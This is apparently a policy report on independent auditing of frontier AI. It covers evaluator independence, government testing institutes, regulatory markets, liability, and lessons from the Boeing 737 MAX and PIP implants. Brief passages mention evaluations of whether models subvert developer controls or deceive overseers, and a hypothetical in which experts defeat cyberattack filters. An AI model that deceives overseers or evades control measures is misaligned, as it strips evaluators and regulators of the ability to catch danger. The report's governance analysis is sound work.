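| Work | Scope | Company's control over publication | What the evaluator may reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR's own tests, with the access OpenAI supplied | OpenAI had to approve the post and could block conclusions based on non-public information | METR disclosed this power in the post |
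| METR's assessment of four developers, February–March 2026 | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | No approval of the report, but companies could redact non-public information or withdraw | METR flagged redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer's controls | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses to confirm a staff member's account |
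| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Selected tests of model alignment | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

A serious weakness of METR's four-company assessment was that any participant could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but if a fifth had expected bad results and withdrawn, the public report would have looked the same.

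Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI to test methods meant to stop models from scheming, so it may have to judge training practices that its own research helped shape. Its experience also makes it one of the few groups able to do this work.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo cannot verify it from the logs it can see, Apollo may report the refusal but not the engineer's account. This protects OpenAI if an employee is mistaken, but it also gives the company partial control over some of the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

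OpenAI also controls many of the assessors' conversations with its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

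Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In a dispute, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings.

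The ban on publishing results about internal-only models applies to the models that outsiders know least about. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its overseers, it could tell the board committee but not the public. The published terms do not mention a right to tell a regulator, and California's SB 53 whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, so an evaluator would need to consult a lawyer before contacting a government office.

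Developers also influence the scope of assessments in less formal ways. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible if a finding would help attackers. But a company that chooses the subject of an assessment can also steer assessors away from its weakest area. For METR's new work at OpenAI, the two organizations agreed on which training run METR would examine, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

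### Are government testers more independent?

Government institutes have a clear financial advantage because no developer can cut their income. They also have legal duties to the public that private contractors lack. But they depend on a developer's consent, so they too have a reason to avoid offending it.

Both institutes have also recruited from developers. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute to lead its research. Staff can also leave for frontier developers, which pay far more than a government. A tester who hopes for such a job faces the same temptation as a private auditor.

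Political control is a larger problem in the United States. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would be renamed CAISI. He said that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. He also told it to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it now both tests the industry and defends its interests abroad.

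The institute's position has been unstable in 2026. The Daily Signal reported that the administration changed a plan to bring in a former Anthropic researcher. The institute has since changed its name again, and Reuters reported that some of its officials would move to the White House. The administration also deleted CAISI's announcements and paused its reports. A private evaluator that let a client do this would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's test of editorial control.

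The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's remit, but it has continued to publish, including a damaging account of its own failed test. On the public record, it is more independent of its government than CAISI is. No statute protects that independence, so a future government could end it.

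The institutes' international network has changed in the same direction. Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) attributes the change to a new focus on the science of evaluation, which should build trust and "support confident adoption" of AI. Better measurement would help every kind of tester, but an institute whose government wants people to adopt AI may be reluctant to publish alarming results.

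### Are there enough auditors?

The White House accord and the Illinois Act will soon increase demand for auditors. California may limit the supply, because AB 1405 prohibits unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

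There is no reliable count of qualified auditors, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or two person-years, to study one kind of risk at one company. The EU Code names four main risks. Work of similar depth on all four at each of the accord's six companies would take

6 companies × 4 risks × 2 person-years = 48 person-years

every year. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. Teams could save time by sharing methods, and Illinois audits may need far fewer specialists because they mostly check whether a company followed its own framework. The accounting firms have plenty of people for that part.

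Specialists will remain scarce for the rest. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. More staff would not solve every problem, since UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

The small number of clients makes dependence hard to avoid. An auditor with three equally large frontier clients gets a third of its audit income from each. Even one that worked equally for all six companies in the accord would get about 17 percent from each. A firm that audits only frontier developers would struggle to meet Brundage and colleagues' condition limiting reliance on a single client. It could take on other work, as the accounting firms do, or sell products, as Apollo does, but both can create new conflicts of interest if the developers are also the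 customers.

### What would the remedies cost?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Evaluators could publish their contracts, staff members' previous employers and their donors' investments in AI companies, although some donors would object and small organisations would have to spend time checking the information. Even careful evaluators keep some of this private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists relationships with developers and funding among the subjects its confidentiality rules cover. Disclosure also leaves the conflict in place, so a reader who learns that an auditor owns shares in its client knows to distrust the report but still has no more reliable report to use.

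Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the rules on them for the company's own programme. Requiring auditors to wait before joining a developer makes a job offer less tempting, but it could discourage people from becoming auditors at all. A wait before moving from a developer to an auditor excludes people with recent knowledge. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and launched AVERI in January 2026, so a two-year rule would have barred him from auditing OpenAI then.

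A pooled fund would make an auditor's income less dependent on any single client. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming from members of the Frontier Model Forum. According to the proposal, philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. The cost to developers would be modest. But the Forum belongs to them, so if it also chose who received the money, the audited companies would be picking their auditors together instead of separately. An outside board would have to make the grants and keep paying evaluators who published unwelcome findings.

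Having an outside body assign auditors would go further, and random assignment was part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Developers would have to give people they had not chosen access to some of their most sensitive systems. They could reasonably demand security checks, but someone else would have to run them, because a developer could otherwise reject a strict auditor as a security risk. The assigning body would also need enough technical knowledge not to send a cybersecurity specialist to judge a virology test.

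Accreditation could remove incompetent or dishonest auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates at several levels and endorsements for specialties, so that a biologist would not have to qualify in corporate governance. Joint teams could then combine the specialists' skills. But large firms can afford the exams, paperwork and inspections more easily than a non-profit with 25 researchers can. The small circle of people who hope to do the audits would also write most of the first standards.

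The main objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude most of the people with the skills to audit frontier AI. Many learned those skills at a frontier developer, and some may still own shares in one. A rule that barred anyone who had worked for any developer in the past five years might leave mainly academics and accountants. Under a narrower rule, a former OpenAI employee could sell their shares and audit Google, while colleagues who had never worked at OpenAI audited OpenAI.

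This objection is much weaker against rules on contracts. Such rules could let an outside panel decide disputed redactions, allow evaluators to report serious dangers to a regulator, and ban silent withdrawal, all without disqualifying any experts. Developers would lose some control over their secrets and publicity. METR's experience suggests that these rules are a good place to start, because METR has refused the companies' money and still held back to protect its access.

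## Should an outside finding inform the regulator or replace its judgment?

An outside finding works best as evidence for a public authority that makes its own decision and has staff able to disagree with the outsider. Two disasters support this view. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and a private certifier passed breast implants that a French company was filling with industrial silicone. Neither case proves that regulators judge well, and the aviation regulator made a bad decision of its own after the first 737 MAX crash.

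In the first design, an auditor or tester gathers evidence and a public authority decides. The EU uses a version of this for frontier models, where external evaluators report their results and the AI Office can act on them under its own legal powers. In the second design, the outsider decides. The June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 would have required a developer to get a private auditor's certificate before releasing a model. In a milder form, a company can release a model without approval, but having approval protects it in court.

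A regulator's approval adds safety to an outside finding only if the regulator makes its own judgment. Suppose an outsider misses 20 percent of dangerous models, and a regulator who studies the evidence also misses 20 percent, for unrelated reasons. If either can stop a release, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of dangerous models get through. If the regulator signs whatever the outsider recommends, 20 percent do. Two separate judgments also hold up more safe models. If each wrongly objects to 10 percent of them, again for unrelated reasons, together they hold up 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent. In practice the two would share some mistakes, especially if the regulator saw only the outsider's evidence.

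### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the most developed case for giving private bodies real authority. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They start by arguing that legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules fast enough (a technical deficit), and that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies decide how much risk the public should bear (a democratic deficit).

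Their solution divides the work:

1. The government sets the outcome. This can be a number, such as the rate of fraudulent transactions a bank approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed private regulator.
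4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators.

A private regulator in this scheme invents its own methods, whereas an auditor applies somebody else's standard. Hadfield and Clark imagine one that requires banks to let its software continually sample their transactions. They expect competition to attract investment in such tools, which they doubt the public sector would build. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), would have governments license several regulators in each field to compete for clients.

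Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme won't suit every situation, and catastrophic AI risk may be one of the worst fits. A government can count car accidents, but it cannot wait for mass-casualty attacks to find out which private regulator was careless. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one catastrophe per 1,000 company-years, it would need about 3,000 company-years without one, by the same arithmetic that limits model tests. Five frontier developers would take 600 years to accumulate that record. The government would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

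Competition also invites evaluator shopping. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which private regulators compete for AI companies, and both groups adopt the strategies with the highest payoffs. In this model, paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch works badly. Companies learn to comply when regulators are vigilant, so regulators stop earning bounties and stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. But the government can only find such misses if it can examine models itself.

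### The legal shield in SB 813

California came close to trying a version of the second design. In spring 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have helped protect its developer in court.

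The effect of such a clause depends on its wording. A complete defence ends the case once the company shows its certificate. A presumption of reasonable care lets the case continue, but the injured person has to overcome it, usually with documents that the company holds. If the certificate is ordinary evidence, a jury decides how much weight it deserves.

Supporters saw the protection as a fair exchange because certification was voluntary and companies needed a reason to accept stricter standards than the law required. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar exchange. Private bodies would hold developers to an "elevated standard of care", and participating developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

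Critics objected that people who might be hurt would lose some of their power to sue without being party to this exchange, while the company picked its certifier and kept the profits. The shield would also make a lenient certificate more valuable, since even a careless one might defeat a lawsuit. ARI wants federal law to ensure that compliance creates no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability.

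The Senate Appropriations Committee held back California's SB 813 in May 2025. The Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026. By then, the version summarised in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* provided for a new state commission and independent verification organizations but did not promise legal protection.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records a later, much weaker clause, which McNerney accepted as an amendment in July. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit of the system under a state standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Another clause prevented courts from holding a company liable solely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards.

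Unless legislators changed this wording before Governor Newsom signed the bill in September, a California developer can show a jury its audit, and the injured person can try to show that the audit was superficial. This seems reasonable because it lets a serious audit help an honest company without letting a bad audit decide the case.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, but it has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers. Boeing ran a unit of roughly 1,500 of its own employees who could approve documents and tests for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

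The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power to move the tail at low speeds. Several FAA staff who judged the software's safety did not fully understand the change, and the FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing.

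Faulty readings set off MCAS on two 737 MAX planes. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Delegation was only part of the failure. The delegates worked for Boeing, which was in a hurry, and 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 internal survey reported undue pressure. Boeing also withheld information. It admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about MCAS.

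The FAA then misjudged evidence it did have. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came about three months after that analysis.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 without abolishing delegation:

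- the FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects for its unit;
- manufacturers may not interfere with those people's work;
- the FAA must review new and unusual safety-critical features before delegating them;
- manufacturers must disclose details of systems that can act without a pilot's command.

Boeing's delegates were insiders, so they were less independent than an outside AI auditor would be. The staffing ratio is a closer parallel, because an agency with 45 people can receive the work of 1,500 but cannot reassess much of it. An AI regulator that approved every release based on private reports could end up in the same position.

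### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its silicone breast implants with cheap industrial gel from about 2001 until 2010. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants.

Before selling an implant in the EU, a manufacturer needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state had authorised to assess medical devices. No government agency had to approve the implant. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and its design documents, which described a medical-grade gel.

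TÜV announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and PIP staff hid the industrial gel beforehand. TÜV did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of finished implants, although purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In March 2010, French health inspectors followed up reports of ruptured implants and found the industrial gel at PIP's premises.

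By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory itself in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent a warning letter about serious manufacturing problems. These were different implants, and the inspection came before most of the fraud, but it gave the regulator reasons to distrust PIP a decade before the company collapsed.

PIP's founder went to prison for fraud, but it was harder to hold the certifier, TÜV, responsible. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Victims' chances of compensation from TÜV depended heavily on where they sued, because German courts rejected claims against it while French appeal courts found in 2021 that it had been negligent.

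The EU kept private certifiers, known as notified bodies, but tightened the rules for them. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires them to conduct surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. National and EU experts jointly examine the certifiers, and expert panels review their assessments of some high-risk implants. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier. Fewer certifiers qualified under the new rules, and the resulting backlog helped persuade the EU in 2023 to give manufacturers several more years to comply.

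An AI company could deceive auditors much as PIP did with its hidden gel, by showing them one model and selling another. An auditor who arrives on a known date and reads files the company has selected would probably miss this. METR faced a similar problem when it investigated the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI at first supplied only transcripts it had chosen. Auditors could look for such a switch by making surprise checks and comparing the model they were shown with the public one, just as an inspector could cut open an implant from the warehouse.

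### Regulators should judge directly

Two proposals in Congress in December 2026 would give the federal government the final decision. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a developer would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model, but that independent verification organizations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law requiring every company to accept them.

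The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put the government's own evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, in effect letting it ban fully automated AI research.

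The best argument for both bills is that how much risk the public should accept is a political question. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits. Some in the industry agree. The California committee quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed FAA-style regulation of AI, including the power to block or reverse a release.

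The 737 MAX also showed the risks of that model. MONITOR is the more exposed of the two bills because its regulator would depend on private tests, and a busy agency might approve whatever the testers passed. SAFE avoids this by having officials do the testing, but it needs many more experts than CAISI has, and officials working inside a company would face the same social pressure as private embedded evaluators.

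Political misuse is a more serious worry. The Commerce Secretary serves the president, and the export controls of June 2026 showed how abruptly the department can take a model off the market. A secretary could use power over releases to punish companies that had offended the White House or favor others. The sponsors of SAFE promise due process, which would have to include published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to mean much in practice.

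Most of SAFE's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, though the secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

### Auditors should judge, with the state supervising them

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress should license private verifiers instead of giving CAISI more money to run tests, because the tests do not exist yet. Nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and the science has to change as models improve. The best independent work, it says, comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would turn them into an industry that could attract money and talent.

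This is a good argument for paying private groups to develop tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether a model is released. If nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, that decision depends on how much uncertainty to tolerate, and a private firm has no special authority on that.

Supporters can reply that public bodies lack the knowledge to decide well. When California planned its commission on AI standards, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for fields from health care to cybersecurity. The objection is fair, though specialist staff could help. But government still has to license the auditors and identify and remove bad ones, and a commission that cannot judge the standards will struggle to judge the auditors who apply them. PIP's implants stayed on sale for years because the authorities behind the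 certifier rarely checked anything beyond the certificate.

Supervised auditors could reasonably have the last word on narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether a company ran six promised tests.

### Government testing should stay voluntary

Voluntary testing has led companies to fix flaws and to show government testers more than a customer would see. If a law made testing mandatory, companies might cooperate less and have their lawyers hand over only the minimum. The technology trade group NetChoice also objects that mandatory audits would put trade secrets at risk, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

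Voluntary commitments can also come much faster than laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and industry leaders signed the White House accord, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The public can't rely much on the accord. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" a few weeks before he signed it, and he or a successor could change course again. ARI objects in its letter that voluntary measures reach only as far as the companies allow. A company with something to hide has the strongest reason to stay out, and a competitor that cooperates may lose weeks by doing so.

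The American arrangement may no longer be voluntary for model releases. In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria."

### Disclosure and liability are enough

Under the fourth approach, nobody outside the company approves anything in advance. The company publishes its safety policies and test results, and it pays damages if its model causes harm. Because the company knows the most about the model and can prevent harm most cheaply, the law gives it a reason to do so and lets it choose how. Courts judge a real event instead of a forecast, and they have the company's internal documents as evidence.

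American law has adopted the first half of this approach more than the second. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over SB 1047, state bills on frontier AI shifted from liability towards transparency. Some members of Congress want to strengthen liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a House Democrat's draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would create a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

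Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage:

- expected damage to the public: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million;
- expected cost to a company that can pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt: 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million.

The company would ignore four-fifths of the danger. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap and would give insurers a reason to inspect models themselves. But no payment can reverse a pandemic, and victims might never prove which model helped the person who started it. Liability therefore suits fraud, data breaches and ordinary hacking much better than the catastrophes that most frontier AI laws were written for.

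### A disagreement one week before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model with filters meant to stop people from using it to break into corporate networks. The company's automated attacks on those filters failed in all 200 attempts. A week before the release, an outside tester reports that human experts got past them in 3 of 40 attempts. The company replies that few criminals have such skills and that its monitoring would catch them. Both sets of results can be correct, and somebody would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

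| Position | Who can stop the release? | What happens if nobody acts by 10 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators judge, as under MONITOR | The federal regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased |
| Regulators judge, as under SAFE | The Commerce Secretary | The model can probably go out if it has met the federal standards |
| Auditors judge, and the law requires a certificate | The licensed auditor | The model stays unreleased |
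| Auditors judge, but a certificate only gives legal protection | The company | The model goes out without the protection |
| Testing is voluntary | The company | The model goes out |
| Disclosure and liability | The company, or a court if someone sues in time | The model goes out |

A power to stop the release can be weaker than it looks. In SAFE's first 18 months, the secretary would have to rely mainly on the emergency power, which its sponsors describe as a response to a "serious and immediate danger", and three successes in 40 attempts by experts might not qualify. If an auditor refused a certificate, the company could ask another licensed auditor, so the state would need to require that the second auditor see the first one's report. Under liability, the tester's report would be damaging evidence that the company knew of the weakness, so its lawyers might persuade it to wait.

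The last column matters most when time is short. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A missed deadline would therefore have the same effect as a favorable evaluation. Under MONITOR, a delay by the regulator would hold up release just as a refusal would. A short pause, perhaps two weeks, would suit this disagreement better than either approach. The company could repair the filters, the tester could repeat the 40 attempts, and the authority would have to publish its reasons if it wanted to extend the pause.

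Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make stopping a model harder than it is now.

The regulator also has to hear about the disagreement. Under a contract like Transluce's with OpenAI, the tester could not publish results on a model that was still internal. Unless the law gave the tester a right to contact the regulator, the official who could stop the model might not learn of the problem until after 10 June.
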